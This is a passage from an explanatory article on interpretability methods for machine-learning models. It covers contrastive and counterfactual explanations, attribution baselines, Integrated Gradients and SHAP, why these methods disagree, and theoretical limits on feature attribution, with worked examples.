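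Even if the argument worked, it would cover only questions about classes. It wouldn't help a loan applicant find out whether the bank had used the right record, or help an engineer find out which training pictures had made the network rely on the corner of a sign. Some questions about classes also have several alternatives, such as "why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo or a fox?" It would be better to answer these separately than to average the two sets of contributions, which gives 2, 2 and 0 and hides the fact that a pink body does nothing to rule out a flamingo.

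### The nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual explanation can identify a different feature from a contrastive one. The contrastive calculation identified the flat bill, but removing the bill produces only a tie. Giving the spoonbill an S-shaped neck raises the flamingo's score to 3 and lowers the spoonbill's to 2, so the output becomes "flamingo". Both explanations are correct, because the bill favours "spoonbill" over "flamingo" even though the neck is the feature that would have to change to reverse the decision.

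The pink body and the flat bill explain why the output was "spoonbill" rather than "fox", but no combination of zeros and ones for these features gives "fox" the highest score. A program could get "fox" only by using a meaningless value, such as −1 for the pink body.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell turn the search for a counterfactual into a calculation. Let x be the original record, f the trained network and y′ the output someone wants. The program looks for a new record x′ that solves

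min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the network's output is far from the target, and d measures how far the new record is from the original. In practice, the program increases λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the output is close enough. To measure distance, the authors suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each by the feature's typical spread in the data, or MAD (median absolute deviation):

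d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This gives less weight to changes in features that vary a lot. It also tends to produce answers that are easier to read because they change only a few features.

The choice of distance measure makes a big difference. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their entrance exam score (LSAT) and their race, which the dataset coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. One black student had a GPA of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28.0 and a predicted result well below average. The program searched for the nearest record with an average prediction, using three distance measures.

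| Distance | Answer with race free to take any value | Answer with race limited to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | GPA 3.5, LSAT 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, race 0 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for spread | GPA 3.5, LSAT 39.8, race 0.4 | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, race 0 |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | GPA 3.3, LSAT 34.4, race 0.1 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, race 0 |

A race of −0.3 is meaningless, as is a pinkness of −1 for a bird, and a GPA of 5.3 is outside the expected range. Limiting race to values it can actually take and adjusting for the spread of each variable gives more sensible answers. All of these answers describe the same network and student, so the differences come entirely from how the researchers set up the search.

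Several counterfactuals may also be equally close, which leaves no mathematical reason to prefer one. Suppose bills vary in flatness and necks in curvature. The flamingo's score equals the spoonbill's if the flatness falls by 1 or the curvature rises by two-thirds. If bills typically vary one and a half times as much as necks, these two changes are the same distance away, and so is every mixture of them.

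Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the closest result, but they suggest that people may benefit from seeing several different results. Which ones are useful depends partly on what the person can change. A loan applicant may be able to earn more but can't change their age. The search also treats features as independent, so it might raise an applicant's income without changing their job. Wachter and colleagues accept this because it would be very hard to build an accurate model of how features affect each other.

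A counterfactual can show that a network depends on the features it changes, but the network may also depend on features it leaves unchanged. The counterfactuals for the black students included a change of race, which showed that the network depended on race. With the last measure in the table, the counterfactuals for white students changed only the LSAT score. A white student who saw only their own counterfactual might have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use race.

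### Concepts instead of pixels

For photographs, the nearest input with a different output often looks identical to the original, because a tiny change spread over thousands of pixels can be enough to change a network's output. Several recent methods therefore compare concepts instead. *Why this and not that?* (2025) gives a logical form for such answers, based on the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that a contrastive explanation should set the causes of P against the absence of corresponding causes of Q. Features common to both cases go into a shared formula. For the birds, "pink body" would be shared, and the differences in bill and neck would remain.

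Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, do something similar with photographs of teapots and vases. Given a teapot, their program finds the vase whose activations are most similar. It lists the internal features that contributed to each classification, removes those on both lists, and presents the rest as reasons for "teapot rather than vase". People may be satisfied with a single reason, such as the spout, but the program gave many more. The features that accounted for the top quarter of the total relevance gave a median of about 17 concepts, and those in the bottom quarter about 100. A reader could reasonably stop at the top quarter, but even 17 is a lot, and someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

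Another approach is to erase concepts from a network's activations and see whether the output changes. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the classification. They call these sets contrastive, but a change to any other class counts. The sets therefore address why the network output "ship" rather than something else, and may not explain why it didn't output "car" in particular.

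Again, there are too many answers. For correctly classified photographs of cars, one search procedure found an average of about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image with one method of erasing concepts, and 167 with another. As with the law students, the result depends on what counts as a change. But many explanations recur from image to image. For most of the groups of images that Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts also tended to apply to more images than longer ones.

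Some of the most widely applicable explanations were strange. One for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and explanations for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal". Canizales and colleagues think irrelevant concepts can help detect networks that rely on the wrong things. That is plausible for "sea", since the sea appears in most pictures of ships. "Sausage" is harder to interpret because the program had only 150 concepts available for this model. If the real cue wasn't among them, the program may have returned a word that happened to have a similar representation.

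### One word rather than another

In 2021, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the subtraction from the bird example to programs that classify text. Most classifiers end with a step like the bird model, in which each class has a list of weights for the final activations, h. Subtracting the weights for Q from those for P gives a list u, and the network prefers P to Q exactly when u · h is greater than 0. For the spoonbill and the flamingo, u is (0, 2, −3). The method keeps only the part of h that lies along u:

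(u · h / u · u) × u

An explanation of why a model chose one class rather than another leaves out everything that supports both classes equally. If a classifier labels someone a dentist from their biography, a mention of a medical centre may help rule out an accountant, but it does little to rule out a surgeon.

Jacovi and colleagues tested this on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models are known to rely on a shortcut, answering "follows" when the sentences share most of their words. The researchers erased the information about shared words from the activations and measured how much the model's preference for "follows" fell. It fell by 0.433 against "neither", on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". The shortcut therefore helped the model choose between "follows" and "neither" but had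 almost no effect on its choice between "follows" and "contradicts", a difference that an ordinary score for shared words would have hidden.

The problem is greater for a language model, which chooses its next word from tens of thousands. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig found that a standard method usually gives most of the credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but many verbs would fit. Their method scores each input word xᵢ, which the model represents as a list of numbers, by its effect on the difference between two candidates:

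score of xᵢ = gradient of [s(barking) − s(crying)] with respect to xᵢ, multiplied by xᵢ

The word "dog" now stands out, since dogs bark more often than they cry. When "walking" is the alternative, the important word is "stop", because people are more likely to want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

Yin and Neubig also used sentences where grammar determines which word matters. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". The contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than the ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The contrastive scores' advantage was usually greater when the important word was further from the predicted word.

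The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentences with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. With scores computed by deleting words instead of using gradients, they were right 63.1% of the time with the ordinary version and 64.6% with the contrastive one. Although the contrastive version raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points here, it raised the share of explanations that students called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%.

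More recent work applies contrasts to longer and less artificial texts. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures by small language models on tests of mathematics, coding, following instructions and using software tools. For each failure, they tried to find the first wrong token (a word or part of a word) and a better alternative, then traced the difference between the two tokens' scores back to the input. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas and the model wrote a comma. The instruction counted against the comma in a larger model but not in the smallest one.

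The hardest part was finding a suitable alternative. Tan and colleagues accepted one only if inserting it led the model to a correct answer and the model had clearly preferred the wrong token. Depending on the test, only 17% to 41% of the failures met these conditions. Many of the others may not have gone wrong at a single word, for instance because the model had a bad plan from the start. Even among the accepted cases, many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. One model correctly began writing 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.4, but then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Knowing which parts of the question influenced that digit doesn't reveal how the model got the arithmetic wrong.

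A language model can also answer a "rather than" question in words. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether such answers are faithful. In one example, a model chose between six films and said it had ruled one out because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length had no effect, so the stated reason seems to have mattered in this case.

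The results were mixed. With three small models and four options per question, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. But the difference wasn't statistically reliable with three other models, or when the original three had six options. In the six-option test, the same irrelevant sentence affected the film the model had named more than one it hadn't mentioned. The named film might simply have been the runner-up, and so easier to move into first place, although a small check on one model didn't support this. About 32% of the specific complaints were also wrong, because the fact the model called missing was already in the profile.

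## What a feature is compared with, and why methods disagree

The spoonbill calculation in effect compared the bird with an animal that has none of the three features. Most feature attributions involve some comparison like this, even when, as here, the question mentions no alternative. Researchers call the input used for comparison the baseline.

The ornithologist was thinking of a flamingo, so a typical flamingo, (1, 0, 1), is a better baseline. Each feature's contribution is now its weight multiplied by the difference between the two birds on that feature. The spoonbill-minus-flamingo weights are 0, 2 and −3 and the differences are 0, 1 and −1, so the contributions are 0, 2 and 3. The missing S-shaped neck, which had no credit before, now contributes the most. The total is 5 because the "spoonbill" score is 2 points higher than the "flamingo" score for the actual bird and 3 points lower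 for the baseline.

The output and the baseline are separate choices, and each changes the result:

| Output to explain | Baseline | Pink body | Flat bill | S-shaped neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill score | No features | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoonbill minus flamingo | No features | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spoonbill score | Flamingo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spoonbill minus flamingo | Flamingo | 0 | 2 | 3 |

All four rows are correct for the same model and the same bird. A chart labelled "feature importance" could show any of them.

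### Averaging along a path

In the bird model, a feature's effect per unit never changes, so one multiplication is enough to calculate its effect. But a network's response can level off as a feature increases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output from 0 to about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. Anyone who looked only at that gradient would conclude that x hardly mattered.

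Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the chosen output, x is the actual input, b is the baseline and i is the feature being credited. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the integral is the average gradient along that path. Programs usually approximate the integral in 20 to 300 steps. The credits always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In the example above, x gets the full 0.993.

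The formula doesn't determine the baseline b. Suppose the output is the product of two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit, because only it differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid answers to different questions.

Many programs use a black image as the default baseline for photographs. Every black pixel then matches the baseline and gets zero credit, however much the network relies on it, so the black tip of a flamingo's beak would disappear from the heatmap. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the photograph, or many training pictures, with the credits averaged over them. The choice of baseline can change whether a feature appears to support an output or count against it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which is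 about detecting floods in radar images, notes that different baselines can suit different scientific questions.

An explanation of a loan decision could use the average applicant, the average successful applicant or the applicant's neighbour as the baseline. If the neighbour also missed two payments, the applicant's two missed payments receive an attribution of zero. Van Fraassen made the same point with his example of paresis and the country club.

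### Filling in what is missing

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, a family of methods from 2017, applies it to features:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

φᵢ is the credit for feature i, and d is the number of features. S is any set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i is revealed after the features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The sum covers every possible S, which makes an exact calculation impractical beyond about 20 features for most models. KernelSHAP estimates the credits from a sample of sets, while TreeSHAP computes them exactly for models built from decision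 trees.

A network can't run with a feature missing, so computing v(S) requires a rule for replacing the features outside S. A program can use values from a fixed baseline, draw values from other records without regard to the known features, or draw only values consistent with those features.

This matters, for example, when a model has two features and outputs feature 1 while ignoring feature 2, which is an exact copy of feature 1 in all the data. Suppose both features equal 1 in the case being explained and average 0 overall.

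| Known features | Output if filled in independently | Output if filled in from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When hidden features are filled in independently, revealing feature 1 raises the output by 1 whether it comes first or second, and revealing feature 2 never changes the output, so the credits are 1 and 0. When they are filled in using the correlation, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. The credits differ because independent filling measures which features the function uses, while filling from the correlation measures how much each feature helps predict the output.

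Researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling for almost all uses because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer to preserve correlations in risk management because independent filling tests a model on records that never occur.

Suppose another model outputs feature 2 and ignores feature 1. It would give the same output as the original on every real record. Filling from the correlation gives both models the same explanation, while independent filling gives all the credit to the feature each model uses. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's network uses applicants' sex therefore needs independent filling, since sex could otherwise get credit just for being correlated with income. But the auditor then relies on the network's behaviour on unrealistic records.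 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic data but not on the artificial records that LIME and KernelSHAP create.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists didn't expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. They were concerned when methods disagreed about which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature counted for or against the output. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

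The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For a network that sorted news by topic, LIME's average correlation with the other methods was 0.273 and KernelSHAP's was 0.113. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.898 when they scored whole regions of a picture. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

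In a second study, researchers showed 25 people, about half of them from the interviews, pairs of explanations selected for strong disagreement. The explanations concerned a network trained to reproduce the risk scores of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Participants' most common reasons for preferring one explanation were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which could be less faithful to the network. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to resolve them.

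### Different answers or different quantities

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this apparent disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a small change near the input, while KernelSHAP measures the effect of revealing features whose values were unknown. They think it would be strange if two such methods agreed. In their view, a difference between methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path, and a rule for replacing or perturbing features; otherwise, it reflects those choices.

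In the bird model, the gradients for the gap between "spoonbill" and "flamingo" are 0, 2 and −3, so the neck has the largest effect. Multiplying them by the feature values gives 0, 2 and 0, which puts the bill first. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split in data on defendants and loans. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed.

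To find the real cases, Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, since scores for pixels and for regions aren't comparable.
2. Compare the baselines and the rules for missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Call the result a substantive disagreement only if the earlier steps haven't accounted for it.

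Krishna and colleagues largely dealt with the third step by using enough samples that adding more would barely have changed the results. They didn't hold the baselines and the rules for missing features constant, so their results are good evidence that people get conflicting charts, but weaker evidence that any chart is wrong.

This doesn't help a data scientist whose software chose the baseline without displaying it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes an attribution. It covers the model and output, the features, the baseline, the rule for missing features, the path or sampling scheme, the method's mathematical properties and the approximation error. The remaining items are a sanity check (such as whether the explanation changes when random numbers replace the network's weights), measures of faithfulness and stability, and the method's known weaknesses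 in that setting. Their example for a credit model covers all ten in one paragraph.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME explanations of one model side by side and invites users to check contradictions against their knowledge of the subject. Three specialists found this useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. But knowledge of the weather or of lending won't reveal when a contradiction comes from the methods filling in missing features differently.

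### Interactions and correlations

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace the differences to two properties of models and data. Features may interact, so that the effect of one depends on another, and they may be correlated. Their example is a model that computes

3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ averages 0, and X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When both equal 1, a method that reveals X₁ alone gives it no credit, because X₂ is still unknown and the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that removes X₁ from the complete record gives it 3. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between X₁ and X₂, so X₁ gets 1.5. X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1, so a method that uses this correlation to fill in missing values also gives X₄ some of the credit that belongs to X₃ in the formula.

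The researchers' program divides the data into regions where these effects are small. Among cases with X₂ = 1, the first term is 3X₁, and all three methods give X₁ a credit of 3. The researchers tested the program on hourly bicycle rentals, where demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. After up to three rounds of splitting, 2% to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model and which two methods were compared.

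The program achieves this by narrowing the comparison, so that 8 a.m. on a working day is compared only with other hours on working days. The explanation then attributes nothing to whether it is a working day, and a reader has to learn the importance of that feature from how the program divided the data. This is worthwhile if the reader wanted to ask about working days anyway. Herbinger and colleagues concede that where effects change smoothly, agreement between methods may require so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

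### Models that predict alike

People may also get conflicting explanations because the explanations come from different models. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a linear one on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values on cases where all five gave the same label. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a linear one. Among defendants rated high risk by both XGBoost (a tree-based model) and a linear model, the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for the linear model.

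The models gave the same labels on the tested cases, but they were different functions. One might give a defendant a 51% chance of being high risk and another a 99% chance. If they reached the same label in different ways, their explanations should differ, as they should for the two models that each used a different copy of the same feature.

Some of the gap may also come from the explanation methods. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the linear model. TreeSHAP has two ways of handling missing features, which give different results when features are correlated. On five of the datasets, using LIME for both types of model reduced the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's use of simple linear approximations, but a mismatch between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP could have contributed.

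Thackshanaramana considers a controlled experiment the strongest evidence that the type of model is responsible. With identical training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and a linear model averaged 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two models were probably identical. The type of model made less difference for neural networks. Two networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly above the 0.509 between a network and either of the other types. Thackshanaramana suggests that networks with different random starting points can learn to use different features. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a similar problem in medical imaging, where heatmaps reproduced poorly from one network design to another.

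Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the correlations among several models' explanations of a case. When the average was above 0.7, another model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. When the average is low, Thackshanaramana would not report any single explanation as the official reason. This is sensible if the question is which facts about a defendant generally predict a high score. If the defendant asks why the court's program gave that score, only that program's explanation is relevant, and it isn't wrong just because other models would have used other features.

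### What remains once the question is fixed

Two people who agree on the model, the output, the features and the baseline, and who compute everything exactly, can still disagree about how to divide a joint effect. For example, a model might square feature 1 and multiply the result by feature 2. If both features equal 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Integrated Gradients gives two-thirds to feature 1 and one-third to feature 2, because the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input is twice as large for feature 1.

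This pair would pass the first three steps of the protocol. The methods still differ in how they get from the baseline to the input, since one moves along a line and the other changes a whole feature at a time. But a reader who asks how much each feature contributed has no obvious reason to prefer either route. Each method satisfies a reasonable set of mathematical conditions, and running the model again won't show which set the reader should prefer.

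The difficulty comes from requiring the features' shares to add up to the total change in output. Returning feature 1 alone to its baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0, and so would returning feature 2 alone. Both results are exact, but together they account for twice the actual change.

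## Whether one technique can serve every purpose

Requiring the shares to add up also has a practical drawback. A method can divide the change in output exactly without showing the reader what would happen if a feature changed.

Suppose a model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The functions x and 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method whose credits add up to the total change in output must give the feature a credit of 1 in both cases. But near the input, x rises as the feature increases, while 4x − 3x² falls. If the output were a loan score, an applicant would need to raise the feature under the first function and lower it under the second to increase the score. The credit of 1 doesn't show which change is needed, but running the model at a nearby point does. At 1.1, the first function gives 1.1 and the second gives 0.77.

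*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same ambiguity arises at any input if the possible models are as flexible as ordinary neural networks.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients normally has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features independently.

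The features must also vary continuously near the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, as a black image or a set of training data normally does. For each behaviour the reader is considering near the input, the possible models must include a function that behaves that way there and continues as a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

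Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input, and has only the credits to go on. Specificity is how reliably the reader accepts "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably the reader rejects it when it is false. Both refer to the worst case over all the possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule the reader might use,

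specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the credits and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on each, and no way of reading the credits is guaranteed to do better.

The proof keeps a function unchanged near the input and changes it everywhere else. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the output equals x between 0.9 and 1.1. To give the feature a credit of −5, the output at 0 must be 6, because completeness makes the credit equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. A straight line can connect 6 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9. The output then rises near the input, yet the feature has a large negative credit. The same construction can pair any local behaviour with any credit, and linearity extends it to models with many features, one feature at a time. A model whose output rises near the input and one whose output falls there can therefore receive identical credits, so no rule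 based only on the credits can distinguish them.

A feature with zero credit can still affect the output. The function x − x² equals 0 at both 0 and 1, so x can get zero credit at 1 when compared with a baseline of 0, even though the function is falling there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. That example doesn't quite fit their theorem, because a criterion is either in force or not, and they expect the result to extend only to discrete features with more than a few values. But a Shapley value is an average over combinations of criteria, so it can still be near zero because opposite effects cancel out.

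The theorem applies to two common uses of these methods. One is recourse, or advising someone which way to change a feature to get a better output. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that shouldn't affect the diagnosis. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the correct answer whenever it exists, while the more complex SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. However, the gradient can be misleading about larger changes.

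### From the worst case to trained networks

Trained networks might rarely resemble functions designed to defeat an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the credits are misleading on average for some simple functions, including ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from a standard bell curve. Suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average one half. At an input of 1, the output is rising if a is more than 0.5, but the feature's credit is positive only if a is more than 2. The credit therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. Across the baselines they considered, the sign was wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

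They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five contained tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three contained images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They could then check how well each method's scores predicted these results.

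SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know how one pixel affects a model's output. The tabular results are more relevant to someone like a loan applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. In their example, the task is to find out whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark. They assume a limit on how quickly the output can change, and look for a change of more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. About 20,000 runs would detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A single feature would need only a handful of runs, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features,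 so this technique isn't universal either.

The theorem rules out one popular family of methods for one kind of question, but it doesn't show that no technique could answer every kind. It doesn't apply to counterfactual searches or to methods that erase concepts. The authors expect a similar result for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features from correlations, but they haven't proved one. The credits also still correctly divide the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. A loan officer who wants to know what separates an applicant's score from the average may need exactly that.

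A reader who knows more about the model can also learn more from the credits. If the reader knows that the function is a straight line, a credit of 1 in the one-feature example means a slope of 1. If they know only that the slope never varies by more than 0.5, an average slope of 1 still guarantees that the output is rising at the input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) generalizes this idea, measuring an explanation by how much it adds to what the reader already knows about the function. Common local explanations add nothing if the reader can assume little about the function, but they become informative if it is known to be simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only simple functions, which least need explaining, can have useful local explanations at every point.

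### No free lunch

A second result from 2022 covers more methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight of them, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all do the same thing. Each one fits a simple model g to the network f in some neighbourhood of the input:

g* = the g in G that minimises the average error ℓ(f, g) over the neighbourhood Z

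G is the set of simple models to choose from, which here are linear. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. Plain gradients use a vanishingly small region around the input. Integrated Gradients uses copies of the input scaled down by degrees to zero, and KernelSHAP switches features on and off.

With 4x − 3x² and an input of 1, the slopes from two of these methods give very different lines through the actual output:

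| Line | Prediction at 0 (true value 0) | Prediction at 1.1 (true value 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 2x, from the gradient | 3 | 0.8 |
| x, from Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1.1 |

Each line is accurate where the other fails. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that this is unavoidable. No matter how well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d(f, G), the smallest worst-case error that any model in G could achieve over all inputs. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation's error is at least that large and building a neighbourhood around it.

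That neighbourhood might be one nobody cares about, such as loan applicants with negative ages. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own theorem is more severe in this respect, because the failure occurs in the region the reader asked about. The no-free-lunch theorem still shows that looking for the best explanation is pointless until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM and several other heatmap methods, which don't fit this pattern.

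The exception is a network that belongs to G, for which d(f, G) is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this as a test for choosing methods. If a model is linear, a good method should be able to recover it exactly.

### Catching some faults and missing others

Earlier experiments supported the same conclusion. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put known faults into image classifiers and checked whether heatmaps revealed them. For one test, they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal.

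The heatmaps mostly showed this. The researchers compared them with a map of where the credit should go, based on the heatmap for the background alone. On a measure of visual similarity where identical images score 1, the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. With a cruder map that gave all the credit to the background, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.08.

To test whether heatmaps could help people find wrong labels, the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures. They then compared the heatmaps for a mislabelled picture with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so someone looking at a heatmap would have little chance of noticing the error. The researchers also replaced some of a trained network's weights with random numbers. Some methods gave the same heatmap regardless of the weights in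 the network's upper layers, so they can't be used to find damage there.

Even a heatmap that reveals a fault may not change what people do. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. When a classifier relied on image backgrounds, most participants noticed that the heatmap highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended selling the classifier anyway. Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a stricter test in which people use explanations to repair a faulty model, and the explanations score well only if the model improves.

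Sparse autoencoders have had similarly uneven results in newer tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the work that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did on them for most of 2024. The team first measured how well the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations, but Nanda thinks they learned little from this. They learned more by trying the autoencoders on particular tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools did better, such as a small classifier trained on the activations.

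### Describing the whole function

However, Räz points out that a description of how a model responds to every possible input entails the answer to every counterfactual question about it. Anyone with such a description could do without the narrower explanations. For example, the formula 4x − 3x² is enough to work out the credit of 1, the slope of −2 at the input, and the point at two-thirds where the output stops rising and starts to fall, though none of these numbers would give someone the formula.

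Räz also acknowledges that if the function is too complicated for anyone to grasp, people have to go back to approximations and particular counterfactuals. He does not expect a formal criterion for when a function is simple enough, because simplicity means different things for different kinds of function.

The argument also covers only questions about inputs and outputs. A complete description would replace many techniques, but not those for studying the network's internal steps or how training produced them.

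### Models simple enough to read

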